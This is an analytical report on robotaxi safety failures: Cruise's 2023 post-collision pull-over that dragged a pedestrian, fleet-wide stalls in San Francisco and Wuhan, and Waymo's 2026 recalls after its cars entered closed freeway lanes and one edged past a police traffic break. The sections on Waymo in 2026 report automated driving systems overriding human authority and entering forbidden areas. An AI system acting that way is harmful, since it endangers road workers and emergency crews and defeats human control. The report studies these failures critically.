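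Exponent also concluded that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked in time to avoid her. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other.

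Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that a car should treat an accident in the next lane as a danger to itself, because nobody can predict where the people and vehicles will end up. He also notes that the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time.

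### Why the car moved off

The collision software used an object's position just before impact to work out which side of the car the object had hit. It had poor information about the pedestrian because it had been losing and regaining track of her since shortly after the Nissan hit her. By the time the robotaxi reached her, she was too low and too close for its lidar to detect anything but one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and registered a side impact.

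The car was already in the outermost lane, as the stop required, so it should not have had to move. But Cruise's digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement. The left front wheel spun, and the left rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. As the difference built up, the car's fault monitoring detected a problem with the car's ability to move, but not the person underneath, and put the car into a degraded state. Exponent calls the result an immediate stop, but the car took three seconds to come to rest, which Koopman considers more consistent with the gradual stop Cruise specified for its fourth state. Without the wheel fault, the car might have dragged her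 for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

### What the car needed to sense

A car that detects a person underneath it should stay still, but detection is difficult because few sensors cover that space. The robotaxi did have some direct evidence. Its left wide-angle camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had also reacted when the front wheel ran over her, 1.6 seconds before the car moved off.

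The car had hit a possible person and the software could not locate that person, which was enough information to justify staying stopped. The software had first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before the impact and had tracked her across the road. If a car's software loses track of someone a few metres ahead while the car is moving, and the car then hits something, that person is probably very close to the car or underneath it. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had also failed to use what it had recorded about a pedestrian moments earlier.

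Exponent found that the car's failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian did not affect its response, because the software treated every small or unidentified object as a possible person. This makes Cruise's design harder to defend, because the car was programmed to respond as if it might have hit someone but could still drive on without locating that person.

The underlying problem was that the software chose the fallback using the same perception that had just failed. The collision software depended on the tracking, just as the signallers' check on the Cambrian line depended on the faulty server. Perception is also especially likely to be wrong in a collision, because the object is too close for some sensors, the impact may have damaged others, and developers have few real examples to learn from.

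The wheel sensors did better because they did not rely on tracking. Designers could use signals like these to block any movement after a collision. A jolt from one wheel or an anti-lock brake reaction doesn't show what the car has hit, but it is enough reason to keep the car stopped.

If the car had waited, people would have had time to help. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. The connection might fail or every assistant might be busy, so the car also has to stay still if nobody answers.

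### The recall and the suspended permits

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the federal road safety agency's summary of its investigation, quotes Cruise as saying that the car "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident" with the new software. Cruise described the defect as pulling over when this was "not the desired post-collision response", which suggests that its cars would still pull over after some other collisions.

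NHTSA had been investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. Among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, it counted five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The cars had taken evasive action in all five. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025, after the recall and after Cruise had stopped operating.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had acted much sooner. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test cars without a driver, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver. The California DMV (2023) stated in its order that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information as one of the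 legal grounds.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise met with the DMV the day after the crash. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview the regulators, concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full 45-second video but had connection problems. In both accounts, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees had been told about it by then. Senior managers were focused on correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision and left out the Nissan.

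NHTSA received the full video that day, but Cruise left the dragging out of two written reports, due one day and ten days after the crash. The omissions led to three penalties in 2024:

- The CPUC imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which Cruise had withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reports.
- Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which also required regular reports on its operations, software updates and traffic violations.
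- Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for giving NHTSA a false record. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years on condition that Cruise improved its safety compliance.

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

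In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service. GM (2024) cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. The company did not mention the crash, but the suspension had already put Cruise's expansion plans on hold.

### Whether to stay put after a collision

The simplest rule would be for a driverless car to stay where it stops after any collision until a person has checked that it is safe to move. This rule doesn't depend on the car understanding what happened, and it would have prevented the dragging. It is also closer to what an attentive human driver would have done, since Exponent judged that such a driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

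But a stationary car can cause another crash. In 2022 NHTSA was already concerned that Cruise cars were braking too hard or becoming immobilised, and so becoming "unexpected roadway obstacles", according to a document reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Report 2382* (2022). Robotaxis had also obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly. After the dragging, Cruise promised in its settlement offer to the CPUC to report monthly on cars that had stopped in a minimal risk condition and blocked traffic until staff retrieved them. The problem is worse when many cars stop at once, as happened in San Francisco and Wuhan.

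Moving immediately does less expected harm than waiting only if

*p* × *M* < *q* × *W*

where *p* is the probability that someone is under or against the car, *M* is the harm that moving would do to them, *q* is the probability of a second crash during the wait, and *W* is the harm that crash would do. Suppose that someone is trapped in 1 per cent of unexplained impacts and that the two harms are equally serious. The car should then move only if waiting carries more than a 1 per cent risk of a second crash. Half a minute on a 25 mph city street, with hazard lights on, is unlikely to be that dangerous. An unlit motorway lane might be.

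The clearest exception to staying put is a car stopped on a level crossing. A train may need hundreds of metres to stop and cannot steer around the car, so if one is coming, staying put does not protect a person trapped under the car either. Fire is a less clear exception. Passengers can usually get out of a burning car at the roadside, unlike those on a train in a tunnel, so the car rarely needs to move. It may need to move if it is in a road tunnel or against an occupied building, provided it can still drive.

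The better default after an unexplained impact is therefore to stay still and call for help, with exceptions for a few specific dangers. Designers can mark level crossings, tunnels and motorways on the car's map in advance, so the car can recognise them without relying on the sensors that have just failed. But the map can also be wrong, as the mislabelled lane edge in San Francisco showed.

### Standards for minimal risk manoeuvres

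The main international standard on these manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1, appeared in July 2024, nine months after the crash. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for them, classifies them as stops in a traffic lane or stops on the shoulder, and gives basic principles for choosing between them. The final draft from ISO (2024) also covers switching from one type to another during the manoeuvre and managing the car once it has stopped.

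The standard contains test procedures for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop that follows the lane. It applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. According to iTeh, a standards distributor, it does not cover the detection methods that trigger a manoeuvre or detailed safety requirements for the whole system. A car could therefore misjudge what it had hit and still stop exactly as the standard requires.

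A separate second part covers pulling over, the manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian. According to Genorma's *ISO/AWI 23793-2*, ISO registered that project in August 2024, and its scope includes how the car should react if something fails during the manoeuvre. For a collision like the one in San Francisco, the most useful test would start before the manoeuvre, with a dummy under the front of a stationary car, and check that the car does not move.

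## San Francisco and Wuhan, where robotaxi fleets stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, stopped in traffic while waiting for remote staff to respond. On 31 March 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Stopping and calling for help is usually sensible for a single car in doubt, as the Cruise crash suggested. But when many cars do it at once, they can block fire engines or strand passengers in fast traffic, and the operator has too few staff to help them all.

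### Why a fleet can stop together

A single stopped robotaxi usually causes little trouble. Other drivers go around it, and a remote assistant gives it guidance or a crew retrieves it. This works only while most of the fleet is still moving. The cars run the same software, so one unusual condition can trigger the same response in all of them. They also share one pool of remote staff and may depend on the same network and servers.

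A safety case that counts only stops per car would not show whether the cars stop one at a time or all together. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars stops in a traffic lane once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, the fleet has about one an hour, and a small recovery team can keep up. If a single fault instead stops every car once in 1,000 hours, the rate per car is the same, but 1,000 cars need help at once. The Cambrian line's safety calculation had also overlooked a shared cause.

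In an early case in 2022, groups of Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco after losing their connection to the company.

### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation belonging to the electricity company PG&E. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Drivers who reach a dark traffic light are supposed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's cars could do this by themselves, but according to the company's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes sent their choice to remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it ran far fewer cars. They made sense on an ordinary day, when a light that looked dark to one car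 might be working but hidden by glare or a parked lorry.

During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, so they could usually handle them. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. Waymo acknowledges that these delays added to the congestion, but blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

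Koopman, the safety engineer who had analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars do seem to have followed their design that day, but the design relied on remote staff answering quickly, so the number of staff was as much a part of the safety system as the software.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, so staff might have to release particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistants handle each car separately. An assistant may correctly tell a car that it can cross the junction while another robotaxi further down the queue is blocking it.

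### How a queue for remote staff builds up

The average number of remote assistants who are busy at any moment is

*busy staff* = *N* × *s* / *T*

where *N* is the number of cars, *s* is the time needed to answer one request, and *T* is the time between one car's requests. Waymo has not published these figures, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

Take 1,000 cars, each of which makes one 30-second request every five hours (18,000 seconds):

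1,000 × 30 / 18,000 = 1.7 assistants

A team of ten would answer almost every request immediately. Now suppose that a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes (300 seconds):

1,000 × 30 / 300 = 100 assistants

The work has grown sixtyfold, although the fleet size and the time per answer haven't changed. In practice each answer would probably take longer, because a junction full of confused drivers is harder to judge through a camera. If each answer took a minute, the fleet would need 200 assistants.

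With only ten assistants, the whole team can answer 20 requests a minute. Serving 1,000 cars once would take them

1,000 / 20 = 50 minutes

so in every 50 minutes, each car would drive for about five and stand still for about 45. At any moment roughly 900 of the 1,000 cars would be stationary. The change would also be fast, with more than half of the fleet waiting within about five minutes of the start of the blackout.

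A queue like this doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. The operator's call centre could therefore answer requests at a steady, seemingly healthy rate while most of its fleet was blocking the streets. The number of cars waiting in traffic lanes, and how long they have been there, is a better measure than requests answered per minute.

### The city's complaints

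On 2 March 2026, San Francisco's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, questioned Waymo and the city's emergency services about the blackout. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages", which may count the same car more than once.

People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times, and at least two of those times emergency workers moved the car themselves. SFCTA also lists at least three cars that directly obstructed emergency services. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

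City staff had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and that one caller waited 53 minutes on hold. The hotline was supposed to help when remote assistance had not freed a stuck car, but Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed both.

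The mayor, Daniel Lurie, bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive. At 5:46 pm, he reported that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). More messages followed over the next three hours.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It ordered the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The company says it did this because the city had advised people to stay off the roads. Lurie said he had called Waymo and asked it to remove the cars immediately, and The San Francisco Standard (2025) suggests that his request may have prompted the withdrawal. By then, the cars had been obstructing traffic for some time. An operator that can see its queue growing could stop taking new bookings within minutes, while most of its cars can still reach a parking space.

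Waymo apologised at the hearing. It had adjusted its driving software, given the hotline's dispatchers more training, and created a way to handle the most urgent problems first. But its representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it had per remote assistant, or when it would have more capacity. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that they also gave no figure for the extra staff hired to handle surges. Without those numbers, the city cannot do the queue calculation for the real fleet and has to rely on Waymo's assurance that the next blackout would go better.

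### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan was the largest market for Apollo Go, with more than 1,000 cars by late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports that cars had stopped and could not move. Some were in the fast lane or the middle of an elevated road with their hazard lights flashing, TechNode (2026) reports. In a video that Reuters cites, a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more.

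Police reported no injuries, but other vehicles ran into some of the stationary cars. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of rear-end collisions, and Caixin Global describes the collisions as minor.

Passengers could open the doors, but those stopped on an elevated expressway may have had no pavement to walk to. Some hesitated to get out, and the longest wait was two hours, according to Gioino (2026), in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*.

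Passengers' experiences of calling for help varied widely. One passenger's car hesitated as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. Its screen displayed a message to stay inside with the seat belt fastened and wait about five minutes for staff. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and learned that it was all right to leave, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger's emergency calls were repeatedly cut off, and the passenger had to call the ordinary customer line more than 20 times to get an answer, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the Apollo Go app meanwhile still showed trips as running normally.

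The five-minute estimate may be realistic when one car breaks down, but not when a hundred do. If a crew needs 20 minutes to reach and clear each car, ten crews would need

100 × 20 / 10 = 200 minutes

or more than three hours, to deal with them all. A message that tells people to stay in the car is also questionable advice if the car is standing in a fast lane and no one is on the way. The safest choice depends on whether there is somewhere to walk to, which the car's map could indicate.

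### What is known about the cause

The Wuhan police attributed the outage to a "system failure" in a preliminary finding. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it was investigating and would publish the results. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what had gone wrong or what it had changed.

Many reports nevertheless blame a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. The best evidence is that Apollo Go's customer service told some callers about a network fault, as EVMagz also reports. This evidence is weak, because agents answering phones during an outage may be repeating a guess or a script. One representative claimed not to know about any widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency also thought a communication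 failure likely, but they were outsiders. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by 凤凰网, the same news site that described the emergency calls, presented the lost connection as the established cause but gave no source.

The pattern of the outage fits a network failure but doesn't prove one. Many cars stopped at about the same time, which suggests a shared cause, but a faulty software update or bad map data could also have stopped them. The trouble with emergency calls could have come from a broken network or from too many people calling at once, and at least one passenger got through quickly. It is also unclear why only about 100 of the city's more than 1,000 robotaxis stopped. The others may have been parked or outside the affected area, or the count may have been incomplete.

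If the cars did lose their connection, the loss could have stopped them in two ways. They may have relied on a server for something essential, such as their route, which engineers would fix by moving those functions into the car. Or they may have been able to drive alone but followed a rule to stop whenever no remote assistant could reach them, which engineers would fix by changing the rule. Unnamed industry insiders told the Chinese outlet The Paper that the cars had probably made a deliberate safety stop after detecting something abnormal, which fits the second explanation. This too is a guess until the investigators publish their findings.

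### The Chinese response

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In late April, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars and that three government agencies had told cities to review their programmes. The Star carried the report as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add cars or expand to new cities, but other operators, such as Pony.ai, kept their existing services running, according to Carscoops.

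*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China was authorising robotaxis again by late July. Around the start of August, before the public had learned why the service had failed, Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan, mostly on quieter roads away from the centre.

On 30 July China issued its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027. The standard was not written in response to the Wuhan outage, since public consultation on the draft closed less than two weeks afterwards, but it covers the same problem. In an interview carried by 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026), one of the standard's drafters explained that a Level 4 car that cannot continue must aim to reach a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic.

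According to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft also limited remote assistance to situations the car could not handle, such as collisions and malfunctions, and required monitoring of the connection. By June, the version submitted for approval required the car's own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to the July article on 凤凰网. This is the most relevant requirement if the cars in Wuhan did stop because they had lost their connection. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance.

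Some cities set staffing levels. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to these rules, describes measures that Shanghai adopted in October 2026 for test and demonstration vehicles. By default, an operator needs one remote safety officer per car, though it can get approval for one per three cars. It must also send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. At one officer per three cars, a fleet of 1,000 would have about 334 officers, more than three times the number needed in the blackout example. That would be ample for a surge in requests, but it wouldn't help a fleet that had lost its network, because the officers couldn't connect to the cars.

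### The case for stopping

The operators argue that stopping protected the people in the cars. When a robotaxi is unsure whether a junction is safe, waiting usually causes a delay, but a wrong guess could cause a severe crash. Waymo adopted its confirmation checks for this reason. It told Fortune that most trips under way during the blackout finished before the cars returned to their depots or pulled over. In Wuhan, police reported no passenger injuries, although the cars had stopped without warning in evening traffic.

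This argument is convincing for a car waiting at a dark junction on a slow city street but much weaker for one stopped on an expressway, as the rear-end collisions in Wuhan show. One night without injuries is little reassurance, since a lorry could have hit one of those cars and killed the passengers.

Stopping also moves some of the risk from the passengers to other people. The patient waiting for the delayed ambulance in San Francisco was not a Waymo passenger and had no say in how cautious its cars should be. An operator that measures safety only by passenger injuries and collisions involving its cars would miss this harm.

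### Remedies and the risks they add

Waymo's main change was to let its cars make more decisions themselves. The new software gives them data on local power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. A light that looks dark is more likely to be dark if the whole district has no electricity, which makes confirmation less necessary. But fewer requests also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. If the cars were wrong about a signal once in 1,000 crossings, a day with 7,000 crossings would include about seven errors. In the worst kind, a car would treat a working red light as a four-way stop and pull out in front of drivers with a green light. Because every car has the same software, a mistake in how it uses the outage data could also appear across the fleet, and it would affect moving cars rather than stopped ones.

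Operators could also stagger the fallback, so that cars don't all stop at once or in the same way. After losing its connection, a car on a quiet street could park immediately, while one on an expressway drove on to the next exit. The added risk is that some cars keep driving with nobody able to help them. This exposure is small if the cars can otherwise drive normally. If 100 cars each drive on for five minutes, the fleet adds

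100 × 5 / 60 = 8.3 hours

of driving without remote help. But the delay could be dangerous if the fault is in the driving software or the sensors. The car therefore has to tell a lost connection from a lost ability to drive, and stop sooner in the second case.

Backup remote staff could shorten a long queue, but few companies would want to pay 100 people for work that normally occupies two. Staff on call for rare emergencies get little practice. They may not know the city, and with hundreds of cars waiting they may approve requests without looking carefully. Training can help, and SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives operators guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. The backup team also needs its own connection to the cars, or one failure will cut off both teams.

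The last option is to let cars stop only outside live traffic lanes, which is close to what the Chinese standard requires of Level 4 cars. This would have prevented the worst situations in Wuhan. But it brings back the risks of pulling over that the Cruise crash exposed, and a safe place to stop may be far away. On an elevated road with no shoulder, for example, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs two minutes to reach an exit 2 km away. In a city centre, a hundred cars looking for kerb space at the same time may not find enough. The operator still needs recovery crews for cars too damaged or faulty to leave their lane, and a more effective way than hazard lights to warn drivers approaching them.

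## Waymo in 2026, and orders from police and road crews

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's driverless taxis stood still when the city needed them to move. In November 2026, Waymo's cars instead drove into closed freeway lanes, and one tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company recalled its fleet.

Police officers, firefighters and road crews have legal authority over traffic but usually no connection to a robotaxi's software. Their orders, given with a raised hand, a patrol car or a row of cones, take priority over traffic lights and lane markings. California's vehicle code, for example, requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless an officer directs otherwise or the driver needs to avoid a collision.

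An officer's hand signal is therefore a weak override, because a driverless car can detect it only through the cameras and perception software of the system the officer is trying to overrule.

### From a raised hand to a stopped car

To obey an order given in the street, the car's software has to complete five steps:

1. **Detect** the person, patrol car or cones.
2. **Judge authority.** A road worker in a reflective vest may direct traffic, but a pedestrian waving to a friend may not.
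3. **Read the order.** An officer's raised palm might be meant for the next lane.
4. **Rank it** above the normal rules and the car's other aims, such as making progress.
5. **Remember it** when the officer is out of view.

Small error rates add up over five steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the car obeys correctly in

0.99⁵ = 95 per cent

of cases, so it mishandles about one order in 20. To mishandle only one in 1,000, it could fail at each step no more than about once in 5,000 times.

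Priorities are hard to rank for cars because no fixed order suits every situation. Aviation could rank collision warnings above controllers' instructions in every case, but whether a car should cross a line of cones depends on the hazard. Crossing may be justified if, for instance, a lorry is about to hit the car from behind. If the hazard is a slow vehicle ahead, the car can usually brake and stay in its lane.

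### The events of November 2026

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The next day, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris, which is called a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that patrol cars turn on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. A Waymo car approached the front of the queue, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. One patrol car had to swerve into the gap to block it, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other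 traffic. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, reports that the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, presumably including those on Highway 101, and three more on 9 November.

California's DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered work zones with workers and equipment present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both carrying passengers and driverless testing. The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. It was much narrower than Cruise's 2023 suspension,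 since Waymo could keep running driverless taxis on ordinary streets.

By 17 November Waymo had paused its freeway service in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had used freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

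On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for the closed lanes, so in the meantime it stopped the cars from using freeways. This partial shutdown was unusually easy because Waymo could tighten the limits on where its cars drive without stopping any of them in traffic. But the cars take slower routes as a result, with more junctions and pedestrians.

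### The earlier work-zone recall

Waymo had already recalled its cars for this problem in June. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events.

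The filing gives two possible reasons for such errors: the software failed to recognise the work zone, or the car entered it because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better cameras would not correct the second error, because the car may have detected the cones and still treated another hazard as more important.

The June update improved recognition and gave work zones a higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible fallback because the car can do it before the software has confirmed the work zone. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs about 84 metres to stop from 65 mph and 18 metres from 30 mph. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered a work zone, where stopping could put it in the way of construction vehicles.

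Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars four days later. The update does not seem to have solved the problem. The June filing lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the two filings may not count events in the same way. But if the update had worked well, there should have been far fewer events in the autumn period.

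### When the officer disappears from view

The other November recall concerns cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but might not stay stopped, according to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the NHTSA notice. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. Waymo finished installing the corrected software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

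In that collision the car had evidently recognised the officer and interpreted the directions correctly, but it seems not to have retained them reliably. Uber's software in Tempe had similarly discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

A short interruption is enough to cause trouble. A lorry 15 metres long that crosses a junction at 5 metres per second hides an officer for about three seconds. If the car treats the order as finished and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it travels

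½ × 1.5 × 3² = 6.8 metres

in that time, which may put it in the path of the traffic the officer was letting through.

A safer design would store the order and keep the car stopped until something cancels it, such as the officer waving the car on. The software also needs a rule for when the officer leaves without doing so, or the car may wait at the junction indefinitely. It could send a request to a remote assistant after a set time, although this would lengthen the queue of requests when traffic lights fail across a city and officers are directing traffic.

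Waymo's cars had also set off too early from stops for school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. The fault was that the cars could rank keeping out of a bus's way above the more important rule of staying stopped for it. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars were designed not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, a car that had correctly stopped could determine that it was obstructing the bus and drive on.

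Waymo updated the cars that November and reported no collisions. But a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Violations continued after Waymo announced fixes for both work zones and school buses, so the DMV has good reason to ask for a demonstration before it lifts the freeway restriction.

### Waymo's crash record

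Waymo responded to the restriction by saying that the incidents near the Highway 101 work zone had caused no injuries or collisions. It told reporters that it was working with California officials to resume freeway service and had paused service in the other areas to evaluate its performance. Rivers reports that the company says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

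If that figure is right, taking Waymo's cars off the road entirely could increase the number of serious crashes, because human drivers would carry the same passengers. That is a good argument against a total ban but a weaker one against the freeway restriction, since the cars can have a good average safety record over all driving and still handle a rare situation badly.

Suppose that human drivers have a serious-crash rate of 1 in every situation and Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.05 on ordinary roads. Suppose also that one mile in 1,000 is in a closed lane, where the cars are 20 times as dangerous as a human driver. Their overall rate would be

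0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.07

or 93 per cent below the human rate. The average would barely change, while road workers faced a large increase in risk.

The lack of collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents is also limited evidence of safety. Even if one such incident in ten led to a collision, 11 incidents would pass without one about 31 per cent of the time.

### Hotlines, manual driving and electronic orders

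An emergency worker who can't make a car obey a gesture has a few other options, the simplest of which is to phone the operator's emergency hotline. A call can resolve an unusual problem with one car because the worker can explain the situation. The hotline works badly in a large emergency, as the 53-minute wait during the blackout showed. It is also too slow for a traffic break, in which an officer is driving and has seconds to react.

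Emergency workers can also get in and drive the car away, as they did at least twice during the blackout. They have to know how to switch off the ADS on each company's vehicles, and moving cars takes them away from the emergency. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter cannot drive them.

An electronic exclusion order, often called a geofence, is an instruction for a fleet to leave an area or stay out of it. A fire department could send one message covering several blocks, and the operator could pass it to every car. This avoids the hotline's two worst problems, because nobody has to wait on hold and one order works for any number of cars. It also avoids most of the five steps, because the order arrives as map coordinates and the software doesn't have to interpret a gesture.

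Planned roadworks are well suited to such orders. The Phoenix closures had been planned, so an accurate electronic record could have kept the cars away even if they missed the signs. Waymo's June remedy included better identification of planned work zones. But crews start late, move cones and close the wrong ramp, so the record will sometimes differ from the road. A car should treat a lane as closed if either the record or its sensors indicates a closure, and slow down if they disagree.

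Electronic orders help less in the first minutes of an emergency. Even with a two-minute limit for passing on an order, a car travelling at 65 mph covers

65 × 2 / 60 = 2.2 miles (3.5 km)

before its operator has to act. It must still recognise a patrol car blocking the road.

An exclusion order also has to cover cars already inside the area. Telling them all to leave might send some across fire hoses or towards arriving ambulances, so the order should let a car park where it is. The order needs an expiry time too, or a street may stay closed to robotaxis long after the firefighters have gone.

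### State and federal rules

California made several of these channels mandatory in July 2026, when Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, took effect. Companies that run cars without a person aboard must maintain an emergency telephone line and equip each car so that a responder beside it can talk to remote staff. Emergency officials can send exclusion orders, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

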